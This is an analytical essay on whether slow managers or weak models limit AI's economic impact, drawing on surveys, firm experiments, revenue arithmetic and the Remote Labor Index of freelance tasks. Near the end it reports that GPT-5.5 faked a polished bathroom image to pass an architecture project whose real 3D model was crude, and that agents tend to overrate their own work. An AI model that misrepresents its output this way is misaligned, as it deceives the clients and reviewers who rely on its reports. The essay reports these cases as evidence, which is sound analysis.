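Copying a worker also changes the risk of a bad hire. Suppose an insurance company needs 100 claims handlers and one candidate in five is bad. A month's trial exposes nine out of ten bad candidates and never rejects a good one. Of every 100 candidates, 80 good ones and 2 bad ones pass, so a candidate who passes has a 2.4 percent chance of being bad. To hire 100 people, the company has to try out about 122, and it will probably hire two or three bad handlers. With AI, it needs only one or two trials before it can make 100 copies. The expected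 number of bad handlers is the same, but there is a 2.4 percent chance that all 100 are bad and make the same mistakes.

A company can cope with two or three bad claims handlers, but 100 could ruin it, so a longer trial would be sensible even if the model later turned out to be excellent. But one long trial takes months, not decades, and other companies can learn from the result.

These obstacles matter much less for work such as tidying up transcripts, which requires no licence. The files are not very sensitive, and mistakes do little harm. Patel was also willing to use models for this work, but still hired people. The argument from hiring is therefore more convincing for cheap, low-risk work of this kind than for medicine or banking.

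New employees usually fill existing jobs, while the large gains from electricity came from redesigning factories. Suppose a car insurance claim takes ten days to settle, including four days of waiting for a claims handler. An instant handler would cut the time to six days, and to cut it further the company would have to change how it deals with garages and payments. Even if that redesign would bring larger gains, the company is unlikely to turn down a cheap and competent handler in the meantime. The need to redesign work can explain why AI workers might at first bring only modest gains, but not why companies wouldn't hire them.

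### Amodei's reply

Patel put the argument to Amodei, who answered that AI takes time to spread, and not only because of the models' limitations. He expects it to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not infinitely fast. He described two fast exponential curves, one for the models' capabilities and a later one for their spread through the economy.

His main example was Claude Code, which a developer can set up very easily. Individual developers and young startups still adopt such products many months before a large company that sells food. The large company's lawyers have to approve the product, which also has to pass security and compliance checks. The company's leaders, who may be far removed from AI, have to see why they should spend perhaps $50 million on it. They then have to explain the decision to managers two levels below them and plan how to introduce the product to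 3,000 developers.

Taking on 3,000 AI workers from one supplier is closer to signing an outsourcing contract, which also involves lawyers, security checks and a large budget, than to hiring one person. Patel could therefore be answered if he objected that nobody goes through all this for a single hire. Companies sign outsourcing contracts regularly, so the comparison supports a delay of months or perhaps a couple of years. Patel said he would accept "a slight slowdown". He objected only to people who say that diffusion is all that separates today's models from AGI, and the two of them agree on that point.

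Amodei also said that large companies had adopted Claude Code much faster than Anthropic's ordinary API, which programmers use to build models into their own software. Some took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process. The companies presumably had much the same executives and lawyers for both purchases, so the product must have made the difference.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that trillions of dollars in revenue could take another year or two to arrive even after AI reaches what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He was sceptical that it would take five years but didn't rule it out. Because he sells AI, he has a reason to blame customers for slow adoption, but he also says that he limits how much computing power Anthropic buys because of this uncertainty. He said that if Anthropic bought enough for $1 trillion of yearly revenue and earned only $800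 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

His caution points to another way AI workers differ from immigrants, which is that every copy of an AI needs chips and electricity. Amodei said that a data centre takes a year or two to build. If every company wanted AI workers tomorrow, most would have to wait. Byrnes expects this to matter less because he guesses that the kind of human-level AI he has in mind could run on something like one consumer gaming chip. But he allows that developers might study such an AI for a while before offering it widely, and that many people would take longer still to start using it.

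### Why new companies have not taken over

If managers at established companies were the only obstacle, new companies could avoid it by hiring different managers and building the business around AI from the start. They would have lower costs and could take the old companies' customers. Byrnes similarly argues, in the comments under his August 2025 post, that if one company becomes inefficient, others will produce the same thing with less bureaucracy and undercut it, unless it has a key patent or uses its market power to keep them out.

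The AI Byrnes describes wouldn't even need human founders. His test for AGI in *Foom & Doom 1* includes writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. If AI could do that, it would hardly matter how slow managers at existing companies were to adopt it. Byrnes thought in 2025 that AI was nowhere near this. He compared existing systems to people who could do narrow parts of running a business but needed someone else to keep assigning them tasks.

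By November 2026, human founders using AI hadn't changed markets much either. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models how people and AI agents form competing companies, reports no big effects on employment or market structure. It does describe leaner startups, flatter organisations, and steady or rising demand for experienced managers who can direct complex work. That demand partly supports Mollick, since it suggests that such managers are scarce.

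In this model, AI agents can also coordinate with one another and form their own organisations. Companies may shrink at first because a human manager can do more with agents. They shrink again once agents become much more capable, because a few agents can then produce all that the market will buy. The model is meant to explain how AI can improve rapidly in many areas while changing the economy relatively little, even though companies in the model compete with each other.

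The lack of a takeover counts against the view that only managers are at fault, but it might not have happened yet for other reasons. An insurer needs a licence, large financial reserves and years of claims data. A startup can automate all of its paperwork and still lack these things. Customers also want to know that their insurer will still exist when they need to claim. They may have long contracts or be slow to switch, which hiring different managers doesn't solve.

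Growth takes time too. If a new insurer starts with 0.1 percent of the market and doubles its share every year, it will have only 0.4 percent after two years and won't pass 10 percent until the seventh. A company founded in 2025 could be on its way to taking over the market and still hardly appear in the statistics for 2026.

Some new companies grow much faster. Amodei says Anthropic went from no revenue at the start of 2023 to a rate of about $10 billion a year three years later. But Anthropic sells AI to other companies, so its growth is evidence that customers will quickly buy a new product they find useful, not that startups using AI can displace insurers or banks.

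Markets that are easy to enter are better places to look. Software needs no licence and little capital, and agents are good at writing it. In early 2026, Patel asked Amodei where the "renaissance of software" was if AI had made programmers so productive. Patel didn't see one at the time. Podcast editing is also easy to enter. If a startup could combine today's models into a service as good as Patel's editors and much cheaper, Patel would be an obvious customer. He was still hiring people, which suggests that the habits of an established company weren't the obstacle there.

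### What AI companies' revenue shows

Patel also sees AI companies' low revenue as a sign that the models aren't good enough. In the December essay, he argues that if AI matched human workers, people would willingly spend trillions of dollars a year on tokens, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions in wages. He says that revenue is "4 orders of magnitude off", or about 10,000 times too small, because the models are nowhere near as capable as knowledge workers.

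The size of this gap depends on what one compares. In the interview, Patel put wages for all human work at more than $50 trillion a year. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, and described $10 billion as the annualised rate at the beginning of 2026. An annualised rate is what a company would earn in a year if sales stayed at their current level, so it exceeds what a growing company has actually earned. If the rate grew smoothly from $1 billion to $10 billion, sales over the whole year were

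(10 − 1) / ln 10 ≈ $3.9 billion

According to notes on a filmed interview from June 2026, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Anthropic had recently become the AI company with the most revenue. At least one competitor was therefore probably earning more at the end of 2025, so AI companies' combined revenue rate was probably at least $20 billion. The table divides wages or spending by various revenue figures, using $20 trillion as a low figure for knowledge workers' wages and $2 trillion for the "trillions" that Patel thinks people would spend.

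| Revenue | All wages, $50 trillion | Knowledge wages, $20 trillion | Spending on AI, $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sales during 2025, about $3.9 billion | 12,800 | 5,100 | 510 |
| Anthropic's yearly rate at the start of 2026, $10 billion | 5,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Anthropic and one equally large competitor, $20 billion | 2,500 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Anthropic's yearly rate after January 2026, about $13 billion | 3,800 | 1,500 | 150 |
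| Anthropic's yearly rate after tenfold growth in 2026, $100 billion | 500 | 200 | 20 |

Patel's figure of 10,000 is about right for the gap between a single company's 2025 sales and the wages of everyone in the world. The gap between several companies' sales and knowledge workers' wages was closer to 1,000, and it was about 100 for the spending on AI that Patel predicts. These gaps are very large, but they were closing quickly. Amodei said that Anthropic added "another few billion" in January 2026, which the table counts as $3 billion. The last row is hypothetical. Amodei guessed that growth would slow somewhat during 2026, and fivefold growth would give $50 billion and gaps twice as large. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* notes that predictions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue had consistently been too low.

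Even an exact figure wouldn't reveal how capable the models are, because revenue depends on several things at once:

revenue = W × c × a × p

AI revenue is the product of the wages paid for the work, the share of the work that models could do well, the share of that part that companies have given them, and the price of AI as a fraction of the wage. Suppose that wages are $20 trillion and AI costs a tenth of what a person does. If models could do half of the work well but companies had given them only 2 percent of that half, revenue would be $20 billion. It would also be $20 billion if models could do only 2 percent of the work well and companies had given them half of that. Managers are the main obstacle in the first case and models in the second.

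The price of AI may also fall a long way. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with AGI in which wages converge to the cost of the computing resources that could do the same work. If competition pushed the price of AI down to 1 percent of today's wages, AI could do all knowledge work and bring in only $200 billion, a hundredth of what people now earn from it. Cheap AI might also create more work, as *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* argues, because companies would buy services that were never worth a human wage. Revenue could then be much higher, but no one could estimate it from today's wages.

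A large gap in revenue could also come from a smaller gap in ability. Patel himself argues that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. A model that matches the average worker may therefore earn less than expected, while a slightly better one could earn far more.

Revenue growth is more informative than the level of revenue. When spending on one company's models rises about tenfold in a year, many customers must have found new uses for them or given them more work. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies in general are too stodgy to adopt a useful product. But it doesn't show whether the companies that are still waiting are held back by the models or by their own managers.

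Patel goes further and concludes that his old idea of AGI left something out. He writes that if someone had shown him Gemini 3, a Google model from 2025, in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work, yet AI companies aren't earning trillions. But people who blame managers would also expect low revenue from a model that could do half of knowledge work. Patel needs the argument from hiring to rule out their explanation, and that argument is much stronger for transcripts than for hospitals.

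## What firms report and what trials inside firms show

AI companies' revenue can't show whether models or managers are holding back their customers. Evidence from inside those customers might, since the two views predict different things there:

| | If managers are the main limit | If models are the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Similar companies with the same model | Results differ widely, depending on management | Results are much the same |
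| Staff training or redesigned work, with the same model | Large gains | Small gains |
| The best-run companies | They get far more out of AI than the rest | They stall on the same tasks as the rest |
| A better model | Little changes until companies reorganise | Use and gains jump |

In Patel's version of the technical view, models fall short because they don't learn on the job. If so, a smarter model that still doesn't learn should change little in work that depends on local knowledge. Finding no jump would therefore count against the general claim that models are too weak, but not against Patel's.

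Most surveys record whether a company uses AI, but not which model it uses or how well the company is managed. Executives often answer these surveys, even though their own management may be limiting AI's effect.

### How many companies use AI

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed this phrase to "in any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing and accounting. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison compared answers to the two versions. Among companies with at least 250 employees, about 12 percent said yes in September 2025, and about 30 percent said yes under the new wording by February 2026. The change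 in wording probably explains most of the difference, though some of these companies must have started using AI in those months.

The bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The new name seems to have made little difference to the results so far. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which collects the bureau's figures, 24.6 percent of American employers used AI in the last survey with the old name and 24.2 percent in the first with the new one. The figure for the two weeks to 1 November was 25.0 percent.

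While the survey question's wording stayed the same, from November 2025 to early October 2026, the share of companies that reported using AI rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent. It never rose by more than 1.1 points between surveys, so there is no sign of a jump when a better model appeared. This is a weak test, though, because developers release new models every few months and companies take time to approve them, so the effects of several releases would blend together. The question is also yes-or-no, so the results miss companies that already used AI and have moved it into more important work.

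In two comparisons, about as many businesses adopted AI as had planned to. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that around 9 percent of businesses at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption by the end of June matched those plans. TechInformed describes a similar comparison by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, in which just over 20 percent of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. If new models had led many companies without plans for AI to adopt it, use should have exceeded the plans by more than that, unless the companies had already expected better models when they made their plans.

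Large companies are more likely than small ones to report using AI. Willison's averages for the six surveys to early October 2026 were 40.7 percent for companies with at least 250 employees and 21 to 24 percent for those with fewer than 50. Large companies could report more use even if their greater bureaucracy holds AI back, because they have more departments where somebody might use it. If each department had a 5 percent chance of using AI, a company with ten departments would have a 40 percent chance of saying yes, even if it managed AI no better than a company with one.

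Firms that use AI mostly use it lightly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers that about 117,000 businesses gave to a longer set of questions between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the businesses using AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, without replacing any. Only about 10 percent of the businesses the bureau contacted replied, so the sample, though very large, may not be typical.

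The same questions covered reorganisation, and the North Carolina Department of Commerce has published the answers for its state. Among businesses using AI there, 63 percent had made no operational changes to support it. Only 16 percent had introduced new workflows, and 16 percent had trained their staff. Both views predict this pattern of adoption without diffusion.

Nationally, businesses that used AI in more functions and invested more in operational changes performed better commercially. It is unclear which caused which, because a business that is already doing well has more money to spend on such changes.

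British figures look higher. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found that 41 percent of businesses that handle digitised data used AI for at least one purpose, as did 82 percent of the large ones. Since 86 percent of British businesses handle such data, about 35 percent of all businesses used AI, assuming the rest didn't. The American share was then around half as large, but some of the gap may come from the survey questions rather than from managers' willingness to use AI. The American question covers only the previous two weeks, and a difference in wording had already more than doubled the American figure for large companies.

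### Why companies say they don't use AI

In North Carolina, 63 percent of businesses that didn't plan to use AI in the next six months said it didn't apply to their operations. About 22 percent cited a lack of knowledge, about 22 percent cited concerns about privacy or security, and 13 percent thought the technology wasn't mature enough. Businesses could choose more than one reason.

In these answers, only about one non-user in eight blames the technology, but "not applicable" can mean several things. A roofing company may be right that a language model can't fix roofs. An accountant who gives the same answer may never have thought about what a model could do, which would be a lack of ideas. Another may have tried a model, found too many mistakes and decided that AI doesn't suit the business, which would be a technical limit.

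Among European Union companies with at least ten employees that had considered AI and decided against it, about 70 percent cited a lack of relevant expertise in 2025, 54 percent cited unclear legal consequences, and 53 percent cited concerns about data protection, according to Eurostat figures reported by BCCI, Bulgaria's chamber of commerce and industry. In 2024, only about 21 percent said AI wouldn't be useful to them. Perhaps companies are less likely to see AI as irrelevant once they have looked into it. A shortage of expertise needn't mean that managers are resistant to change, however. If experts are scarce and expensive, the shortage is an adjustment cost.

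Finance chiefs are more critical of the technology. AI Native Landscape reports that 42 percent of the non-adopting companies in a survey of 748 finance chiefs called AI "too immature" to invest in, about three times the share in North Carolina. The finance chiefs were answering a question about investment, though, and may still have considered AI good enough to try.

### What executives have seen so far

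Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They worked with central banks to get busy executives to reply. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 69 percent of the companies used AI, but 89 percent of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. More than 90 percent reported no effect on employment.

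The 89 percent includes companies that don't use AI. If only users saw an effect, the remaining 11 percent of companies would be about a sixth of all users. That is still very few, but AI may have saved time at other companies too. Yotzov and colleagues define productivity as sales per employee, so their measure picks up saved time only if managers use it to increase sales or employ fewer people. Suppose AI saves each of an insurance company's 100 claims handlers a tenth of the working week. If the company keeps all 100 and has no more customers than before, its sales per employee stay the same. If it manages with 90, sales per claims handler rise by 11 percent.

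The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that most British businesses using AI saw their workforce become more productive, but most had not seen revenue change. In the survey of finance chiefs, Baslandze, Edwards and Graham also found that executives perceived larger productivity gains than the measured ones. They think the extra revenue is probably still to come. It is also possible that the executives overestimated the gains and that the extra revenue will never come.

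Executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. That is a little under half a percent a year, about what Tyler Cowen predicts AI will add to growth. American executives expect 2.25 percent over the same period. Someone who blames managers could argue that these low forecasts are a sign of the problem, since the average respondent used AI for only an hour and a half a week. People who hardly use AI may not know what it can do or what it still gets wrong.

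Later surveys report better results. *AI Is Starting to Pay Off* (2026), published in September by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), says that almost half of companies now generate value with AI. A year earlier, BCG had described a small group of companies moving further ahead of a large, struggling majority. The models improved a great deal over that year, while companies' habits seldom change so quickly, so the change gives some support to the technical view. But redesign that companies had started earlier may also have begun to produce results, as the J-curve would predict. "Generating value" is also a weak standard, since a company could meet it with one successful project.

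McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent. Both groups could buy the same improved models, so something other than the models must explain why the share rose only among large organisations. Management is one possible explanation. Another is that a large company repeats each task more often, so it can spread the cost of setting up an agent over more work.

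In *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (2026), Ming Lu, an adviser to the investment firm KKR, uses McKinsey's survey to blame the way companies are organised for limiting AI's effect. Lu writes that only 6 percent of organisations are "high performers", for which AI affects operating profit by more than 5 percent. These organisations are three times as likely as others to have redesigned workflows from end to end, which only 21 percent of all adopters have done.

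The figures look different from the other direction. Of 1,000 companies using AI, suppose that 60 are high performers and 210 have redesigned their workflows. If high performers are three times as likely to have redesigned, about 34 of them have done so, along with 176 of the others:

| | High performers | Others | Share that are high performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned workflows | 34 | 176 | 16% |
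| Did not redesign | 26 | 764 | 3% |

Companies that redesigned their work were about five times as likely to be high performers, which fits Lu's argument. But about five out of six of those companies did not become high performers. Either they redesigned badly or too recently, or the models weren't good enough for the redesigned work. Some of the high performers may also have redesigned their work because AI already suited it unusually well.

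### Experiments with the same models

Experiments avoid this difficulty, because researchers can choose companies or workers at random and change one thing while everyone has access to similar models.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when companies give workers an AI tool and change nothing else. The experiment covered 7,137 office workers at 66 companies. For six months, randomly chosen workers had the tool inside the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. In the second half of the experiment, about 80 percent of these workers used it, and the users spent two hours less on email each week. The researchers detected no change in the amount or kind of work people did.

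People saved time on a task they controlled themselves, while the rest of the job stayed the same. We would expect this if companies must redesign work for AI to have a larger effect. But the experiment doesn't show that redesigning work would have had a larger effect, because it had no group of companies that tried it.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. In it, 776 professionals developed product ideas with or without AI, either alone or in pairs that combined a commercial and a technical specialist. People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it, and pairs with AI did only slightly better on average than individuals with AI. A manager who introduced AI but kept the pairs would be paying two people for little more than one could do with AI, so much of the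 saving in this exercise would come from reorganising the work. But the exercise was short, and nobody had to turn the ideas into products that sold.

*Mapping AI into Production*, a 2026 paper by Hyunjin Kim, Rembrand Koning and a colleague, comes close to testing whether managers act once they see how others have reorganised. The researchers chose some startups at random from a group of more than 500 and gave them examples of how other companies had reorganised work around AI. These startups found over 40 percent more uses for AI than the others and went on to earn nearly twice as much revenue.

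This is the best evidence here that a lack of ideas holds companies back. The problem affected even startups, which have few layers of management and no old departments to protect. The size of the effect is uncertain, since a few very successful startups can raise the average revenue of a whole group. An insurer with thousands of employees couldn't reorganise as easily after reading the same examples. The startups could also have been short of both ideas and capable models.

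The consulting firm Bain (2025) offers a rougher comparison for established software companies. It reports that teams using AI assistants become 10 to 15 percent more productive, and that companies which also redesign the rest of their development process gain 25 to 30 percent. Nobody assigned companies to these groups at random, so the companies that redesigned may have been better to begin with. Even at face value, a 30 percent gain means that 23 percent fewer people could do the same work. That is a large reduction but far from replacing most programmers, so redesign around the models of 2025 evidently left a lot for better models to do.

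### The report that 95 percent got nothing

The most famous figure in this debate comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which reported that 95 percent of organisations were getting zero return from generative AI. The report attributes this mainly to the tools, though people often quote the figure as proof that companies don't know how to use AI. According to the report, the core barrier is learning, not infrastructure, regulation or talent, because most generative AI systems "do not retain feedback, adapt to context, or improve over time". Patel made a similar argument in June 2025, the month NANDA's research ended.

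According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Deliver ROI* (2025), users often preferred ordinary chatbots for drafts but rejected them for critical work because they lacked memory. This matches Patel's experience that models help with small tasks but can't take over a job.

The 95 percent failure rate is much less reliable than its fame suggests. MIT NANDA surveyed 153 leaders, held 52 interviews and reviewed over 300 publicly reported AI projects. These methods are reasonable for collecting explanations but poor for estimating a failure rate across the whole economy. Among the 52 organisations interviewed, 5 percent would be two or three. The publicly reported projects are also unlikely to be representative, because companies choose which ones to announce.

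The headline figure also depends on which organisations are counted. Virtualization Review (2025) reports that 60 percent of organisations evaluated AI systems built for businesses, 20 percent reached a pilot, and 5 percent put one into production. The 95 percent with no such system in production therefore include the 80 percent that never ran a pilot. Among organisations that did run one, a quarter went on to production, which is still a poor record but five times the rate for all organisations. These figures don't measure returns, because a system in production doesn't necessarily make money.

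NANDA also found evidence for the rival view. Workers at more than 90 percent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their work, while only 40 percent of companies had official subscriptions, according to Fortune (2025). Many employees evidently found the models useful before their companies paid for them. Medium-sized companies moved from a pilot to full use in about 90 days, but large ones took nine months or longer. Projects with outside partners succeeded twice as often as projects that companies built themselves. Since outside partners and internal teams could mostly buy the same models, the difference probably came from how people built and introduced the tools, unless companies gave their partners the easier projects.

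NANDA's complaint concerns whole products, so it doesn't establish what kind of learning is missing. A tool that doesn't retain a customer's corrections might need a model that can change its weights, as Patel thinks, or just a well-designed store of notes, as Nathan Lambert argued. NANDA, which stands for Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture, also has an interest in the answer, because a finding that static tools are the problem supports the case for work on agents.

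### Bain's account of the missing savings

Blake (2026), in *AI Business Value Capture Sits at 38%, Bain Finds*, attributes to Bain the finding that companies realise only 38 percent of the value they expect from AI, based on 951 companies and 63 business processes. Blake attributes the gap to measurement and governance rather than model quality, which seems to support the view that slow managers are holding AI back. But Bain's own brief on its survey of 951 companies doesn't contain the 38 percent figure or mention the 63 processes, so the figure is best left out of the argument until Bain's own account of it is found.

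The brief does report how much companies planned to save and how much they saved. The survey, which Bain completed in April, covered companies with more than $100 million in revenue in nine sectors, including insurance. Among companies that measured their savings, the results were:

| Reduction in costs | Companies that aimed for it | Companies that achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 25% | 40% |
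| 11% to 20% | 37% | 29% |
| 21% to 30% | 17% | 10% |

By a rough calculation, companies achieved about 80 percent of the savings they had planned. This assumes that companies fell in the middle of each range in the table, at 5, 15 and 25 percent, so that planned savings contribute 11.05 points to the overall average and achieved savings contribute 8.85. If every company in the lowest range of achieved savings had saved nothing, the figure would still be 62 percent. The table leaves out about a fifth of the companies, which could change the result a good deal. But a shortfall of this size would be an ordinary disappointment and not a sign that AI had failed.

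Bain concludes, "The technology worked. The value didn't arrive." Its other figures cast doubt on the first claim. Only 7 percent of companies run fully autonomous agents. The most common arrangement, at 38 percent of companies, requires a person to approve what the agent does, and another 32 percent have a person step in when the agent can't handle something. Bain thinks such oversight is right for now and blames companies for basing their budgets on full automation. That criticism may be fair, but companies need people to check an agent mainly because it makes mistakes, so a more reliable model would also have brought the results closer to the budgets.

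If the technical view is right, even companies that met their targets should stall. In half of these companies, agents could at least work within set limits without a person approving each step, compared with 38 percent of companies that missed their targets. That difference fits the argument about managers, but the other half of the successful companies had not got past the stage where people approve an agent's work. Some of the gap may also reflect easier work rather than better managers.

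Access to data was the most common obstacle in the survey, at 41 percent. Companies that met their targets cited it slightly more often than those that missed them, by 44 percent to 40. Bain treats this as a matter for the board. But people can work in companies with messy data because they learn and remember which spreadsheet is out of date and which colleague has the real figures. Part of what executives report as a data problem may therefore come from the models' inability to learn such things on the job.

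Bain's example of success fits this reading. A finance team at Amazon uses AI to follow changes in value-added tax rules around the world. The time for each change fell from 26 minutes to 2, and experts accepted 80 percent of the AI's summaries without edits. The rules are public and in writing, so the model needs little knowledge of how Amazon works. Bain recommends starting with tasks like this, where the data is already available. That is sensible advice, but it implies that current models suit some of a company's work better than the rest.

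### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Bain advises companies to redesign their processes, roles and ways of working before they introduce agents. In another article, it says that companies which modernise their workflows and workforce together increase their operating earnings by 10 to 25 percent. Consulting firms sell help with such changes, so Bain would be likely to find fault with execution whether or not execution was the main problem. If the main problem were the model, a client might do better to wait for the next one, and a consultant would earn nothing from the wait. This incentive doesn't make Bain's advice wrong, and some of the advice is cheap to follow. Bain says that deciding who answers for an agent's mistakes costs nothing and takes an afternoon.

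Suppliers have a similar reason to blame something other than the product when AI projects fall short. *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,005 executives by Genpact, a company that runs business processes for others. On average, 49 percent of the AI projects they had funded in the past two years had delivered the expected value. "Technology is not a problem," said Sanjeev Vohra, Genpact's technology chief. Newsweek ran the article with an advertisement for a Genpact-sponsored webinar on the subject.

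Executives also rate themselves generously. In Genpact's survey, 77 percent said that their organisation had a defined approach to using the time that AI saves. Yet 46 percent named difficulty in using that time as an obstacle, making it the most commonly named one. The two shares add up to 123 percent, so at least 23 percent of the executives must have had an approach that, by their own account, was not working well.

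The respondents to Bain's survey were executives, and they named access to data as an obstacle more often than a lack of support from executives. Companies that missed their targets tended to mention small budgets and competing priorities, which sound like other people's decisions. Few managers can report a lack of imagination, because a manager who has never thought of a better way to do the work doesn't know that there is one. Such a manager would probably tick "not applicable", the same answer as a business with little use for AI, such as a roofing firm.

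The bias can also work against the technology. An executive who has spent millions on AI may find it easier to tell the board that the tools were immature than that the company introduced them badly. An employee who fears losing their job may be quick to say that a model can't do it. NANDA's interviewees may have blamed the tools' lack of memory for either of these reasons, or because the tools really did forget what they had learned.

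Other consultants also distrust such answers. In *AI Talk Is Cheap. Value Creation Is Rare*, Pidun, Job and colleagues (2026) write for BCG that companies tell investors what leaders think investors want to hear, and that surveys reflect what companies say about themselves. The paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared early adopters' reasons for using AI with what later happened in their industries, and the two did not consistently match. If companies can't reliably explain why they are using AI, their explanations for not using it deserve no more trust. Stronger evidence comes from observing what companies do when they are given new ideas or a better model, so the experiment with startups is a better guide to the value of ideas than executives' survey answers.

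## What happens when managers are not in the way

We can judge how much managers matter by looking at cases where no reluctant manager is involved. In some tests, a model receives a complete piece of paid work, and graders compare its result with a professional's. These tests don't require a lawyer to approve a contract or a department to change its habits. Some employers, above all the companies that make AI, are also clearly keen to use it. Where models still fall short in these cases, the cause must lie in the models, the tools around them or the information they had to work with.

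Cases where managers are not in the way can show that models limit AI's effect on the economy. They can't rule out that managers limit it too, because a company may use only a small part of what a model can do. They also don't show that a model failed because it can't learn on the job, since it may have failed for another reason, such as being bad at drawing.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete freelance jobs that people have already done for money. Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it. They collected 550 projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept 240, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The work includes architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the files the freelancer started from and the finished work. The median project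 took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few big jobs raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. They decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. An almost finished project counts as a failure. These are the best scores so far:

| Date | Best system | Share accepted | Projects out of 240 |
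|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though early reports, including one in the newsletter Import AI (2026), put it at 16.1 percent. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) takes the November score from the comparisons Anthropic published when it released *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the same comparisons, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21 percent.

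Better models explain only part of the rise, because the organisers also got better at putting models to work. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and an agent had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. The organisers had also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. They found that agents tend to overrate their own work and that the criticism improved the results. This gives a little support to people who blame managers, since it shows that organising the work differently can get more out of the same model. But all three models in the July round had this kind of set-up, and their scores still ranged from 6.3 to 15.8 percent.

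Few of the failures at launch came from information the client had left out. Scale Labs classed 45.6 percent of the failed projects as poor work, some of it "child-like", and 35.7 percent as incomplete, with videos cut short or files missing. Other projects had broken files, or showed a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Freelancers also have to start from a stranger's brief, so this kind of work needs less local knowledge than most, yet models were still bad at it in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt's view that models were often just confused or bad at long tasks fits these failures better than Patel's does.

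If models failed because they couldn't build up knowledge during a job, longer projects should also have gone worse than shorter ones. The Center for AI Safety found that the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the human working time increased. Models couldn't manage some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some pieces of digital art that would take a person hours. The finding is weaker than it looks, though, because a job that takes a person days may take a model so little time that everything fits in its context window.

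The index leaves out most of what Patel thinks employers pay for. It excludes projects that require direct contact with the client and those whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. A high score would therefore show that AI can take over many one-off commissions, but not that it can replace someone a company works with every week.

Even for one-off commissions, a client has to sort the acceptable projects from the bad ones, which is work on top of paying for the AI runs. If every Fable 5 run in July had used its full $150 limit, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. The true cost was lower because most runs stopped before the limit. At November's success rate and the same limit, each acceptable project would cost at most about $363.

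The organisers also tried using an AI judge, which they tuned until it accepted about as much of older models' work as people did. When they tried it on newer models, it accepted 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's projects (about 45), while human evaluators accepted 8.3 percent (about 20). At least 25 of the projects it approved were therefore not good enough. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, and AI judges are bad at operating such programs for the same reasons that AI workers are. A company that insists on human checkers for this kind of work is therefore sensible, even if the checkers make AI look slow and expensive.

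### An employer that tried to automate itself

Epoch AI, the research group behind the board-game test, is an employer with no reason to resist AI, since its staff study AI for a living. In early 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave the best available agents real tasks from his own job. He reported that the agents failed all of them, but predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

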